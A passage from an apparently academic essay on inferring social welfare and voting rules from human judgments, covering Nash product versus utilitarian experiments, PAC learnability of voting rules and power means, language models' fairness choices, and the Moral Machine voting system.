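| $1, $101, $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| $51, $51, $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Moore and colleagues also tested whether charts changed the answers. An area chart showed the gains as bars, so that the proposal with the largest sum covered the most area. A volume chart showed each proposal as a box whose three sides were the three groups' gains, so that the proposal with the largest product filled the most space. Four groups of 102 participants saw the area chart, the volume chart, both or neither. Each person judged four scenarios, giving 408 answers per condition. The two rules conflicted in 216 of these and agreed in 132, and the rest involved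 ties.

| Charts shown | Nash product's choice (of 216) | Sum's choice (of 216) | Remaining answers (of 216) | Shared choice when the rules agreed (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116 | 37 | 63 | 56 |
| Area | 165 | 26 | 25 | 97 |
| Volume | 145 | 38 | 33 | 85 |
| Both | 158 | 24 | 34 | 100 |

In every condition, people chose the proposal favoured by the product by a wide margin, with 54% of the answers when there were no charts and 67% to 76% when there were. Its share was highest with the area chart, which illustrated the sum, and this suggests that the charts didn't steer people towards the rule they illustrated. The proposal favoured by the sum was chosen about as rarely as the one that neither rule favoured, so some of the few people who chose it may have done so by mistake.

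The cases on which the rules agreed served as a control, since anyone following either rule would choose the same proposal. With charts, 64% to 76% of answers matched that choice. Without charts, only 42% did, and guessing would have given 33%. The bare numbers were evidently hard to use, so the chart conditions deserve more weight. However, their results describe a select group, since all the participants were experienced Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, and only 646 of the 3,239 people who took the qualifying chart-reading test answered every question correctly.

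The wording may also have favoured the product. "Which is the best compromise?" is a narrower question than "which outcome is right for the group?", and someone might think that a group should sometimes take the largest total instead of compromising. In the version that Moore and colleagues gave to language models, the instructions added that several parties might have to accept slightly less to "balance the desires of the group". For some theorists, the word "compromise" already implies a particular rule. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) defines a compromise between two parties as the policy that maximizes the minimum utility.

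### Rivals that predict the same answers

A victory over the sum doesn't show that people follow the product, because other rules also reject large inequalities. Moore and colleagues tested one that takes the average gain and subtracts a penalty for differences between groups:

(1 − α) × average gain − α × average difference between two groups.

At α = 0 this is the ordinary sum, and at α = 1 only equality counts. Moore and colleagues report that participants preferred the option selected by the product rule at every value of α for which the two rules selected different options. But at α = 0.2 and α = 0.3, the rules always selected the same option in the scenarios used for this comparison.

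This follows from the numbers in the scenarios. The main set, which Moore and colleagues call "Focused", used only gains of 1, 51 and 101. If we ignore which group gets which amount, three groups can receive these gains in only ten combinations. The product ranks them as follows, from worst to best.

| Gains | Product | Gains | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 101, 101 | 10,201 |
| 1, 1, 51 | 51 | 51, 51, 51 | 132,651 |
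| 1, 1, 101 | 101 | 51, 51, 101 | 262,701 |
| 1, 51, 51 | 2,601 | 51, 101, 101 | 520,251 |
| 1, 51, 101 | 5,151 | 101, 101, 101 | 1,030,301 |

For any α between 1/5 and 1/3, the penalized average ranks the outcomes in the Focused scenarios in the same order as the Nash product. So does leximin, a rule that gives absolute priority to the worst-off group and compares the second worst-off, then the best-off, only to break ties. Every answer that favours the Nash product in these scenarios therefore equally favours leximin.

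The plain minimum rule never ranks two proposals in the opposite order from the product in these scenarios either, although it leaves more proposals tied. Moore and colleagues report that people strongly preferred the product to the minimum, but choices between tied proposals are weak evidence about whether people care most about the worst-off. Their second set of scenarios, "Random", provides better evidence because gains could take any whole value from 1 to 101, so a proposal with a slightly lower minimum can have a much larger product. They found the same general preference for the product in that set, which supports it against a strict priority for the worst-off. They compared the product with the penalized average only in the Focused set, so the penalized average remains a possible explanation.

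### Why discriminating cases are rare

The Focused set is also narrow because the sum and the product give opposite rankings for only one pair among the ten combinations, (1, 101, 101) against (51, 51, 51). For every other pair, the two rules agree or the sum is tied. Moore and colleagues counted how often the rules disagree in their generated scenarios and in three existing collections of moral judgments.

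| Cases | Conflicts | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused scenarios | 162 | 19,657 | 0.8% |
| Random scenarios | 172,144 | 999,901 | 17% |
| Value Kaleidoscope | 1,521 | 98,694 | 1.5% |
| NLPositionality | 3 | 291 | 1.0% |
| Moral Machine | 89 | 12,600 | 0.7% |

Value Kaleidoscope lists the values that bear on everyday dilemmas. The table gives its share as 15%, but the counts work out to 1.5%. NLPositionality compares how demographic groups rate various kinds of conduct, and the Moral Machine asked people around the world whom a driverless car should spare. Moore and colleagues had to convert all three into utilities and group sizes, and they describe the resulting rates as rough estimates.

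A researcher who drew Focused scenarios at random would need about 120 of them to find one where the two rules conflict, and over 2,000 to find the 18 conflicts that Moore and colleagues used. Almost all the other verdicts would fit both rules. A rule could therefore match 95% of people's judgments and still be wrong, since a few careless answers would outnumber the conflicts. High overall accuracy is weak evidence for a rule unless the researcher reports accuracy on the conflicts separately.

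Choosing the conflicts in advance solves this problem, but the results then describe only those conflicts. Participants rejected the sum's choice in most of the selected cases, but across all the Focused scenarios the sum and the product would seldom lead to different choices. The choice of rule still matters, because a system that makes millions of decisions will meet many rare cases. One dilemma in Value Kaleidoscope is whether Owen may send flowers to his friend Jake's girlfriend in Jake's name, hoping to help the couple reconcile. When Moore and colleagues combined the relevant values, the sum came out against sending the flowers and the product came out in favor.

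### The baseline of the Nash product

The Nash product depends on its baseline, so whether it conflicts with the sum can depend on the starting point for measuring gains. Suppose each group in the example above already receives $100 off every visit, and the researcher states total savings instead of new ones. The totals are then $101, $201 and $201 under the first proposal and $151 for everyone under the second.

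| Measured from | Product of the unequal proposal | Product of the equal proposal | Larger product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present situation | 10,201 | 132,651 | Equal |
| $100 below it | 4,080,501 | 3,442,951 | Unequal |

Adding 100, or even just 30, to every number reverses which proposal has the higher Nash product. The unequal proposal has the higher sum either way. A participant who chooses equality therefore gives evidence for the product if gains are measured from the present situation, but against it if they are measured from $100 lower. The researcher can use her verdict to test the Nash product only after fixing the baseline.

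Researchers choose the baseline in different ways. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) uses what each person gets if the parties fail to agree, whereas *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI systems, uses the lowest payoff each player could get in the game. Moore and colleagues describe the baseline as 1 in one note, but describe gains as measured from 0 in another. If the baseline is 1, a group that gains 1 counts as having gained nothing, which makes the whole product zero.

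In the grapefruit problem, Yaari and Bar-Hillel calculated the Nash product from three baselines, and each baseline led to a different division. If Smith gets all the avocados and g is the number of grapefruit Jones gets, the products are as follows.

| If the two men fail to agree | Product to maximize | Best g | Share choosing it (needs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gets anything | 100g × (1,200 − 50g) | 12 | 2% |
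| Each gets half of all the fruit | (100g − 600) × (600 − 50g) | 9 | 8% |
| Smith gets only the avocados, Jones nothing | 100g × (600 − 50g) | 6 | 0% |

None of the three fits the 82% who chose g = 8, so the needs verdicts count against all these versions of the product. In the tastes version, 35% chose the division that fits the first baseline and 24% chose the one that fits the second. A researcher who is free to pick the baseline after seeing the verdicts can make the Nash product fit many verdicts that it did not predict.

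As the constant added to every gain grows, ranking outcomes by the product becomes more like ranking them by the sum. This probably explains some of the low rates of conflict in the existing collections. In the examples that Moore and colleagues give from Value Kaleidoscope and the Moral Machine, all the scores lie between 1 and 2, so the product ranks outcomes as if everyone already had a substantial amount.

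Another family of welfare functions avoids the problem. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) contrasts the power means with Kolm functions, named after the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm. Doubling everyone's utility doubles a power mean, while adding the same amount to everyone's utility raises a Kolm function by that amount. A Kolm function therefore ranks outcomes the same way wherever gains are measured from. But its ranking can change with the units, for example if the researcher switches from dollars to cents without adjusting the function. Researchers who cannot agree on a baseline could include Kolm functions among their candidates if they can agree on units.

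### How much inequality aversion?

One can estimate where people fall between the sum and the product, instead of asking which of the two they follow. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, surveyed a representative sample of 2,068 British adults. They measured utility by life satisfaction, which people report on a scale from 0 to 10. They told respondents that helping someone move from 2 to 3 was worth 100 units, then asked them to rate each higher step from 0 to 100.

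Layard and Oparina fitted a function in which the value of a small gain to someone at level U is proportional to U^(−a). This is the power mean family again, with a = 1 − p, so a = 0 gives the sum and a = 1 gives the Nash product with a baseline of zero. The median answers gave a = 0.48, about halfway between the sum and the product.

Here too, the result depends on the baseline. The table compares the median answers with the values the Nash product implies when the baseline is the bottom of the scale and when it is five points lower.

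| Step | 2→3 | 3→4 | 4→5 | 5→6 | 6→7 | 7→8 | 8→9 | 9→10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |
| Product from 0 | 100 | 71 | 55 | 45 | 38 | 33 | 29 | 26 |
| Product from −5 | 100 | 88 | 79 | 71 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 52 |

The product fits the median answers badly when scores are measured from 0 and well when they are measured from −5. So people may be only moderately averse to inequality, or they may follow the product but not regard a score of 0 as no welfare at all. More answers of the same kind won't distinguish between these explanations unless something else fixes the zero point.

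Many respondents also found the task confusing. About 21% said the questions made no sense at all, and their answers gave a = −0.10, which means almost no concern for inequality. Among those who said the questions made complete sense, a was 0.61. People who struggled tended to give every step the same value, which looks like utilitarianism but may only have been a way to finish the survey.

Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) got a much more egalitarian result with a different type of question. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, they asked people to choose between distributions of life satisfaction without knowing their own place in them. To compare the studies, Layard and Oparina set the value of moving someone from 2 to 4 at 100. Moving someone from 8 to 10 is then worth more than 50 in their own data, but only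 between about 2 and 12 in the other study, depending on how one combines the answers. The Nash product measured from zero implies 32, which lies between the two studies' values. Part of the gap may come from caution, because people who might end up at the bottom themselves have a selfish reason to avoid unequal distributions, while a planner choosing for strangers does not.

The grapefruit verdicts are even further from the British median. When Smith got 20 milligrams from each fruit, 82% of respondents preferred 400 milligrams for each man to 600 for Jones and 360 for Smith. In Layard and Oparina's function, with a baseline of zero, this choice requires a value of *a* above 7. Such a large gap makes it doubtful that the public has a single degree of inequality aversion.

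### Agreement or a floor?

Moore and colleagues interpret the preference for the product as evidence of "contractualist" intuitions. Contractualism is the view that the right outcome is one that the affected parties would agree to. John Nash introduced the product in 1950 as a solution to bargaining, so people who prefer its results may be imagining what the groups would agree to. This would fit with *Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and Tenenbaum, 2024), which proposes that much moral thinking uses shortcuts that approximate such an agreement. Moore and colleagues do not suppose that participants multiplied numbers in their heads.

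A simpler explanation is that people dislike leaving a group with almost nothing. In the only outright conflict that the Focused scenarios allow, the proposal with the largest sum gives one group a gain of 1, while the alternative gives everyone 51. Someone who rejected any proposal with so small a gain, and otherwise took the largest total, would make the same choices as someone maximizing the product, without thinking about agreement. This also fits two earlier experiments that Moore and colleagues cite, in which people preferred a larger total to a larger minimum, since a person can reject very small gains without giving the worst-off absolute priority.

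The grapefruit verdicts also favour the simpler explanation. One bargaining rule, the Raiffa–Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, did predict the popular division in the original needs problem. It gives each party the same fraction of the most he could hope for. But when Smith's benefit per fruit fell from 50 to 20, this rule still gave Jones eight grapefruit, and only 7% of respondents agreed. Most people gave Smith more to make up for his worse metabolism.

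An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying what the groups get if they fail to agree. Suppose group A would then get 40 and group B nothing, and the two proposals would leave the groups with (60, 60) or (80, 40), which have the same total. The gains over the fallback are 20 and 60 under the first proposal, with a product of 1,200, and 40 and 40 under the second, with a product of 1,600. Nash bargaining therefore favours (80, 40), which gives A more because its fallback is better, whereas concern for the worse-off group favours (60, 60). Moore and colleagues never varied the fallback, so their results cannot show whether people give any weight to bargaining power. Until someone runs such a test, the safer conclusion is that people reject very unequal gains when a much more equal option is available with a moderately lower total.

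### Language models as judges

Moore and colleagues also gave their scenarios to language models, with written descriptions of the calculations in place of the charts. When the rules conflicted, GPT-4 chose the product rule's proposal in 60 to 67 of 72 answers in each condition, and never chose the sum rule's. Claude 3 was almost as consistent. But when the rules agreed, GPT-4 picked their shared choice in only 16 to 26 of 40 answers. With the area description it scored 45%, against 73% for people who saw the area chart. GPT-4 could usually identify the largest area or volume when asked for it directly, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the gap. *Perceptions of Compromise* (Moore, Levine and Choi, 2024), an earlier conference summary, reported simply that people and capable models both prefer the contractualist approach. The agreement cases show that the models matched people's choices when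 the rules conflicted but didn't match their judgments in general.

Later studies found that the form of the task matters a great deal. For *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, problems of dividing goods that an earlier study had given to people. People often preferred the most equal division. The models rarely produced it when they had to devise a division themselves, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked it from a list. Moore and colleagues used only lists, so their results may not predict what a model would propose on its own.

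In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models, including GPT-5, distribute a long series of tasks among 12 weaker models, counting each task received as a benefit. They conclude that most models leaned towards utilitarianism, because the models accepted severe inequality for the sake of output. Yet simply favouring the most productive recipients scored 122 on efficiency, while the best model scored 69. GPT-5 in its high-reasoning setting scored 44, only somewhat above the 34 for random assignment. A model whose allocations are both unequal and inefficient isn't maximising the utilitarian sum very well, so its choices may reflect poor planning as much as a view about fairness.

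## How many verdicts it takes to identify a rule

Ambuehl and Bernheim could manage with 17 verdicts per planner because they chose revealing profiles in advance and considered only 22 rules. Computer scientists who study voting have asked how many verdicts it takes when the cases arrive at random and the class of candidate rules is much larger, or even infinite. In their version of the problem, a judge has some rule f* in mind but may be unable to state it. A learning method receives a sample of profiles with her verdicts and returns a rule f from a class F. The error of f is the probability that it gets a new profile wrong,

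err(f) = Pr[f(P) ≠ f*(P)],

where the new profile P comes from the same source as the sample.

A class of rules is *PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if, for any ε and δ above zero, some method, given enough random cases, returns a rule with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of cases may depend on ε, δ and the class, but not on which rule in the class is true or how common each kind of case is.

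For a finite list of rules, the proof takes only a few lines. A rule with an error above ε matches n random verdicts with a probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The chance that any such rule on the list matches all n verdicts is therefore below |F|·e^(−εn), where |F| is the length of the list. This falls to δ once

n = (ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With 22 rules and ε = δ = 0.05, 122 random verdicts are enough. With 22 million rules, 399 are enough, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. But the list has to be restricted. Five named voters can rank four options in about eight million ways, and if any assignment of winners to these profiles counts as a rule, the formula gives about 220 million verdicts, far more than there are profiles.

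### Scoring rules and knockout contests

Scoring rules can use infinitely many different point values, so counting the rules doesn't tell us how many verdicts we need. That number depends on how freely the rules can combine answers across profiles. A class of rules *shatters* a set of profiles if we can name two different answers for each profile such that, however we pick one of the two for each profile, some rule in the class gives all the picked answers. The *dimension* of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters.

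In the Zurich profiles where the workers are split between CBA and ABC, B wins if the middle score is above 0.6 when the split is three to two for CBA, and above 0.8 when it is four to one. A scoring rule can therefore choose C in both profiles, B in both, or B in the first and C in the second, but not C in the first and B in the second. This means scoring rules don't shatter this pair of profiles. With three options they don't shatter any other pair either, so their dimension is 1.

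Procaccia, Zohar and colleagues proved in *The learnability of voting rules* (2009) that for m options the dimension of the scoring rules lies between m − 3 and m. It can't exceed m because a scoring rule compares two options in a profile using a list of m numbers, which are the differences between the number of first places, second places and so on that each option received. The rule multiplies each difference by the points for that place, and the sign of the total decides between the options. Among any m + 1 such lists, one is a linear combination of the others, so the rule's answers on the others can force its answer on that one, which makes some pattern of answers across the m + 1 lists impossible.

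Fitting the rule is also easy. Each verdict for an option x means that x scored at least as much as every other option, so it gives a set of linear inequalities in the points. In the example above, picking B and then C gives 5s ≥ 3 and 5s ≤ 4. Standard linear programming quickly finds points that satisfy thousands of such inequalities, if any exist.

Rules built from pairwise majority contests can be much harder to learn. A *voting tree* is a knockout schedule in which two options meet at each branching point and the one the majority prefers advances. The same option may enter the schedule in several places. Procaccia and colleagues showed that with 2k + 2 options the dimension of this class is at least 2ᵏ. For each of 2ᵏ patterns of majority preference, they built a small tree that elects option b under that pattern and option a under the others. Since b beats a, joining any selection of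 these small trees gives a large tree that elects b under exactly the selected patterns.

Any method needs at least d/(16ε) verdicts to learn a class of dimension d with error ε, if d is at least 8, ε is at most 1/8 and δ is below 1/4. For an error of 5% with 42 options, that is at least 49 verdicts for scoring rules and at least 1.3 million for voting trees.

The difficulty comes from the enormous variety of trees, not from majority contests as such. If a tree has at most L places where options enter, the dimension grows only in proportion to L log m. Researchers who put Condorcet's criterion on a short list of candidate rules, as Ambuehl and Bernheim did, can test it with as few verdicts as Borda's rule requires.

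Even so, specific pairwise rules seem harder to imitate in practice. In *Learning to Elect*, Anil and Bao (2021) trained neural networks on simulated elections with up to 29 candidates, each election labelled with the winner under a known rule. The networks matched plurality every time and Borda in 95% to 99% of elections. They matched Copeland's rule, which elects the option that wins the most pairwise contests, in only 81% to 83%, and Maximin, which elects the option whose worst pairwise result is best, in 75% to 80%. Copeland's rule often produces ties, which may explain part of its lower match rate.

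### Committees and axioms

A group that elects a committee has far more possible outcomes, about 5 × 10²⁰ if it chooses 20 candidates out of 100. Caragiannis and Fehrs (2021), in *The Complexity of Learning Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules*, proved that the number of verdicts needed to learn a rule from one family still grows only polynomially in the number of candidates, m, and the number of seats, k. In these elections, each voter approves some of the candidates, and a committee gets f(x, y) points from a voter who approves y candidates, x of whom are on the committee. The committee with the most points wins. Each rule in the family is defined by roughly k(m − k) values of f.

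The proof counts sign patterns. The difference between two committees' scores is a linear function of the numbers f(x, y), and the signs of these differences determine the winners. An older theorem limits K linear functions of ℓ variables to (8eK/ℓ)^ℓ patterns of plus, minus and zero, out of 3ᴷ conceivable ones. To shatter N profiles, the class needs at least 2ᴺ patterns, so N cannot be large.

Caragiannis and Fehrs suggest that a website could ask experts to choose the 20 best theatre performances in a city each week for ten weeks, fit a rule that derives these choices from visitors' approvals, and then use the rule instead of the experts. But with 100 performances, the full class of rules has about 1,700 parameters, and in the worst case the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Ten weeks are unlikely to be enough unless the website restricts the class,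 for instance to rules that ignore how many performances a visitor approved, which have about 20 parameters.

Even when the verdicts contain enough information to identify a rule, computing it from them may be infeasible. Confirming that a committee wins under a rule in effect means comparing it with every other committee. Caragiannis and Fehrs proved that even with a single example, deciding whether any non-trivial rule in the class makes the given committee win is as hard as showing that a network contains no large set of mutually unconnected points. Computer scientists know no efficient general method for that problem and doubt that one exists.

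*A Linear Theory of Multi-Winner Voting* (Xia, 2025) gives a more general theory that covers axioms as well as rules. It represents a profile by the number of voters who cast each possible ballot, so each profile is a point in a space with one axis per ballot. Flat boundaries divide the space, and the outcome depends only on which side of each boundary the point lies on. If a rule picks the outcome with the highest score, and the score is a weighted sum with η adjustable weights, the class of such rules has dimension at most η. Counting the free parameters therefore gives a researcher a simple guide to how much data is needed.

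An axiom fits the same framework if we treat it as a function from a profile to all the committees that satisfy it. The judge would then mark every committee she finds acceptable, and we would try to infer the principle behind her marks. Xia considers axioms of proportional representation, which a committee violates when some sufficiently large group of voters has a justified complaint. If we leave the definition of a justified complaint open, the dimension grows doubly exponentially. With five candidates it is at least 890,000, even for axioms that treat all candidates alike.

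A researcher can instead fix the principle and use the verdicts only to determine how strictly to apply it. One such principle is the *core*, which rules out a committee if some group could use its fair share of the seats to elect candidates whom all its members would prefer. An approximate version has two adjustable numbers, one for how large the group must be and one for how much its members must gain. For five candidates and two seats, this version has dimension at most 84.

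### Learning a power mean

All these methods take ballots as input. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, start from utilities instead. They want to infer a policy maker's priorities from her past decisions, such as those of health officials who closed and reopened schools during the Covid-19 pandemic. They assume that she ranks options by a power mean, now with a weight wᵢ for each person:

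M(u; w, p) = (Σᵢ wᵢuᵢᵖ)^(1/p) for p ≠ 0, and Πᵢ uᵢ^(wᵢ) for p = 0.

The utilities are positive and the weights add up to 1. Lower values of p again give more priority to the worst off. Above p = 1 the function favours inequality, and as p approaches infinity only the best-off person counts. *Optimal Voting* (2026) describes this case as largely representing unfairness and includes it mainly because it belongs to the family. Pardeshi and colleagues defend the choice of family by citing a proof that only weighted power means satisfy a certain set of axioms. One of these, scale invariance, requires that multiplying everyone's utility by the same number never changes the ranking.

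Suppose two people have equal weights and one option gives them utilities of 1 and 9. The option's power mean is ((1 + 3)/2)² = 4 at p = 1/2 and √(1 × 9) = 3 at p = 0. Someone who prefers (4, 4) to (1, 9) must have a p below 1/2, because the power mean rises with p. If she also prefers (1, 9) to (3, 3), her p is above 0. At p = 1/4 the power mean of (1, 9) is about 3.48, so asking her to compare it with (3.48, 3.48) would halve the remaining range of p.

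She could also rate the option directly. If she says that (1, 9) is as good as 3.48 for each person, her p is 1/4, and no more questions are needed. Pardeshi and colleagues analyse both kinds of data. For ratings with known weights, the dimension is 1 for any number of people, because an option's power mean passes any given value only once as p rises. But few policy makers rate each option with a number, whereas their past choices reveal many comparisons.

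Comparisons are less informative because a preference can reverse more than once as p rises. For example, (1, 5, 6) and (2, 3, 7) have the same sum, 12, and the same sum of squares, 62, so their power means are equal at p = 1 and p = 2. The first option has the higher mean between these values, and the second has the higher mean below 1 and above 2. A judge who chooses (1, 5, 6) reveals that her p lies between 1 and 2, but a judge who chooses (2, 3, 7) could have a p below 1 or above 2.

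For d people with known weights, Pardeshi and colleagues show that the answer to each comparison reverses at most 2d − 1 times as p varies. The reversal points of n comparisons therefore divide the possible values of p into at most (2d − 1)n + 1 intervals, within which no answer changes. Shattering the n comparisons requires 2ⁿ different sets of answers, so 2ⁿ cannot exceed (2d − 1)n + 1. This limits n to eight for 18 people and to 25 for a million people. If the weights are also unknown, the number of comparisons needed to learn the rule grows roughly in proportion to the number of people.

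### Judges who make mistakes

Real judges make mistakes, and Pardeshi and colleagues model these in two ways. In the simpler model, each answer comes out reversed with the same probability ρ. This multiplies the required number of comparisons by 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is about 1.6 when 10% of the answers are wrong, 6.25 at 30% and 100 at 45%. In the second model, close calls produce more mistakes:

Pr(she prefers u to v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ[ln M(u) − ln M(v)])).

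A higher τ means a more consistent judge. If her p is 1/4, she chooses (1, 9) over (3, 3) about 82% of the time when τ is 10, but only 54% of the time when τ is 1. Allowing for inconsistency is more realistic, but it also shows that p is hard to narrow down, because the most useful comparisons are between options she values almost equally, and she is most likely to get those wrong.

The table shows how the number of examples grows, leaving out constant factors and the dependence on ε and δ.

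| Data | Known weights | Unknown weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | ξ² | ξ² d log d |
| Comparisons without mistakes | log d | d log d |
| Comparisons with a fixed error rate ρ | log d / (1 − 2ρ)² | d log d / (1 − 2ρ)² |
| Comparisons with more mistakes on close calls | τ²κ² | τ²κ² d log d |

ξ is the highest possible utility times the difference between the highest and lowest possible utilities, κ is the logarithm of their ratio, and τ stands for the largest allowed value of τ. The entries in the last row are not directly comparable with those above, because the method there also has to estimate τ and its target is the probability of each answer.

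The guarantees are too cautious for planning a survey. For 18 people with known weights, the theorem on comparisons needs about four million comparisons to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the fitted rule's error rate is within ten percentage points of the best in the class. If we assume that the judge never errs and that her p is one of 71 listed values, the formula for finite lists gives 146 comparisons for an error of 5%.

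The algorithm that Pardeshi and colleagues use does rely on such a list. It tries every p from −3.5 to 3.5 in steps of 0.1, gradually adjusts the weights for each p to reduce the prediction error, and keeps the best combination. Adjusting p gradually too would be risky because preferences can reverse several times as p changes. In one of their examples with six people, the correct p is above 6, but a gradual search can get stuck between 3 and 4.

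Pardeshi and colleagues tested the algorithm with data from a charity that delivers donated food. An earlier project, WeBuildAI, had estimated how much each of 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and recipient organizations, valued sending a donation to each of several hundred recipients. The test used these utilities but a simulated judge, with p set to 2.72 for ratings and −1.62 for comparisons. With more data and less noise, the fitted weights approached the true ones in both cases. The fitted p also approached 2.72 for ratings but varied more for comparisons. In another simulation, with invented utilities and known weights, only 71% of the training answers were correct on average, yet the fitted rules predicted over 93% of the error-free verdicts.

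These tests show that the algorithm can recover a power mean from noisy answers when the judge uses one. They provide no evidence that any policy maker uses a power mean, since no person judged the options.

Accurate prediction also doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of p. The power mean of (1, 9) is 1.15 at p = −5 and 1.07 at p = −10. A researcher can use this option to tell the two values apart only by comparing it with an equal split that gives each person between 1.07 and 1.15. If such cases are rare, a fitted rule can satisfy the PAC guarantee with either value. Similarly, a fitted rule can satisfy it with either the sum or the product in Moore and colleagues' main set of scenarios, because the two give opposite rankings in under 1% of cases.

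### When the true rule is outside the class

The strongest PAC guarantees assume that the judge's rule belongs to the class. Suppose instead that she rejects any option that leaves someone with less than 2, and otherwise takes the larger total. Then no value of p fits all her verdicts. She chooses (3, 3) over (1, 9), which implies a p below 0, but she also chooses (2, 8) over (4.5, 4.5), which implies a p above 1/2, since the power mean of (2, 8) is exactly 4.5 at p = 1/2.

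The best-fitting p then depends on which questions the researcher asks. If nine in ten resemble the second question, any p above 1/2 predicts 90% of her held-out verdicts, and she looks close to a utilitarian. If nine in ten resemble the first, a negative p predicts 90% of them, and she looks strongly averse to inequality. More verdicts of the same kinds would not correct either impression. For a judge whose rule is outside the class, the theorems of Pardeshi and colleagues limit only how much worse the fitted p does than the best p, and here even the best p mispredicts one verdict in ten.

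Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that imitating a decision maker with a misspecified model raises ethical questions, but argue that the axioms behind the power means reduce the risk. However, people's verdicts can violate these axioms even if the axioms are good reasons to want a power mean. The judge in this example violates scale invariance, because doubling every number in the first comparison makes her choose (2, 18) over (6, 6). Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents departed even further from the power means, since they gave different verdicts about needs and tastes when the utilities were identical.

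Procaccia and colleagues proved that, with enough voters and options, almost every voting rule has no scoring rule that agrees with more than about half of its verdicts. This is because there are far more possible voting rules than scoring rules, so the scoring rules come close to only a tiny fraction of them. An extreme case is the rule that elects the option that the most voters rank last, which agrees with any given scoring rule on at most one profile in m.

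However, this result gives equal weight to every profile and every conceivable rule, and nearly all of those rules are senseless. It doesn't show that scoring rules describe human verdicts badly, and the rules fitted in Zurich predicted most held-out choices. A researcher can look for misspecification by checking whether the errors cluster in one type of case. Repeating some questions also helps, because careless mistakes should vary between attempts, while the judge with a minimum of 2 would give the same "wrong" answer each time.

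### When the utilities are wrong

The theorems on power means also assume that the utilities are known, although in practice somebody has to estimate them. Suppose the researcher states each person's gain in money, and the judge believes that a gain of x is worth √x to the person who receives it. If she adds up these values, she ranks options by Σ√xᵢ, which gives the same ranking as a power mean of the money amounts with p = 1/2. The researcher would report a moderate aversion to inequality, although the judge is a utilitarian who thinks that an extra dollar matters less to the rich. More generally, if the judge values an amount x at xᵃ, with a above zero, and applies a power mean with parameter q, the fitted p is a × q, and the researcher cannot separate a from q using the judge's verdicts alone.

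Moving the zero point also changes p. If the researcher adds 10 to every number in the first worked example, the same two verdicts imply that p is between about −3.2 and −0.9 instead of between 0 and 1/2.

Fitted weights are similarly ambiguous. At p = 1, recording one person's utilities on a scale twice as large halves her weight relative to everyone else's. A low weight for the food charity's volunteers might mean that the charity cares less about them, or only that their utilities are recorded on a larger scale. At p = 0, changing the scale doesn't affect the weights, so how serious the problem is depends on p, which the researcher is trying to find.

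How much a researcher must know about people's utilities also depends on p. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) shows that one question per voter is enough to estimate an option's average utility, if there are enough voters and utility is assumed to depend linearly on the option's features. A rule that penalizes inequality also requires knowing how utilities vary between people. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, two comparisons per person can, under suitable assumptions, reveal the whole distribution of preferences, which makes it possible to apply any welfare function. A data set with one comparison per person may therefore be useless for testing whether a judge is utilitarian, even if it is adequate for applying a utilitarian rule.

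### When new cases differ from the old ones

PAC guarantees apply only to new cases from the same source as the training cases, as *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (2026) notes about the work on committees. For example, the judge discussed earlier insists on a minimum of 2. If everyone is above that level in nine out of ten training cases, the fitted rule predicts 90% of her verdicts. If a shortage then pushes someone below it in half the cases, the same rule predicts only 50%, although neither her values nor the fitted p has changed.

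Anil and Bao found that their networks still imitated voting rules well on real elections and with numbers of voters that were not in the training data. But each of those rules applied in the same way to every election. A person's verdicts might follow one pattern when the stakes are small and another when someone could lose a home, and a sample of only small-stakes cases contains no information about the second pattern.

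Choosing discriminating cases creates a milder version of the same problem, because the sample no longer resembles the cases the rule will be used on. A rule that fails on 20% of deliberately difficult cases might fail on only 1% of ordinary ones. To estimate its error rate in use, a researcher needs a second set of verdicts on cases drawn at random from the intended setting.

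## Voting systems built on crowdsourced dilemmas

The Moral Machine was much larger than the experiments with planners. It was a website where visitors chose what a driverless car should do when its brakes fail and someone must die. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 visitors to build a system that can choose among any options such a car might face. Each answer is a case vote. Nobody asked the visitors what the car should do when people disagree, so the aggregation rule has to come from another source.

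### From 18 million answers to one decision

A visitor judged 13 dilemmas in a session. In one of them, the car can kill either a group of pedestrians crossing on a green light, including a female doctor and a cat, or its own passengers, including a male executive and a girl. Noothigattu and colleagues describe each option by 23 features. These record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 types of character, and how many there are in total. The system then works in four steps:

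1. Collect comparisons between pairs of options from each voter.
2. Fit a model of each voter's preferences to her answers, so as to predict how she would rank options she never saw.
3. Combine all the voters' models into a single summary model.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, use the summary model to generate a profile for the options at hand, and apply a voting rule to that profile.

A car would reach the last step only if it had no technical way to avoid the accident and the law did not dictate the choice.

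The second step uses the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a standard account of inconsistent choice. It treats a voter's utility for option x as a random draw from a normal distribution,

U_x ~ N(μ_x, 1/2), with μ_x = β·x.

Here β is the voter's list of weights, one for each feature, and β·x is the sum of the option's features multiplied by those weights. The voter picks whichever option gets the higher draw. The difference between two independent draws has a variance of 1, so she picks x over y with probability

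Pr(x over y) = Φ(β·x − β·y),

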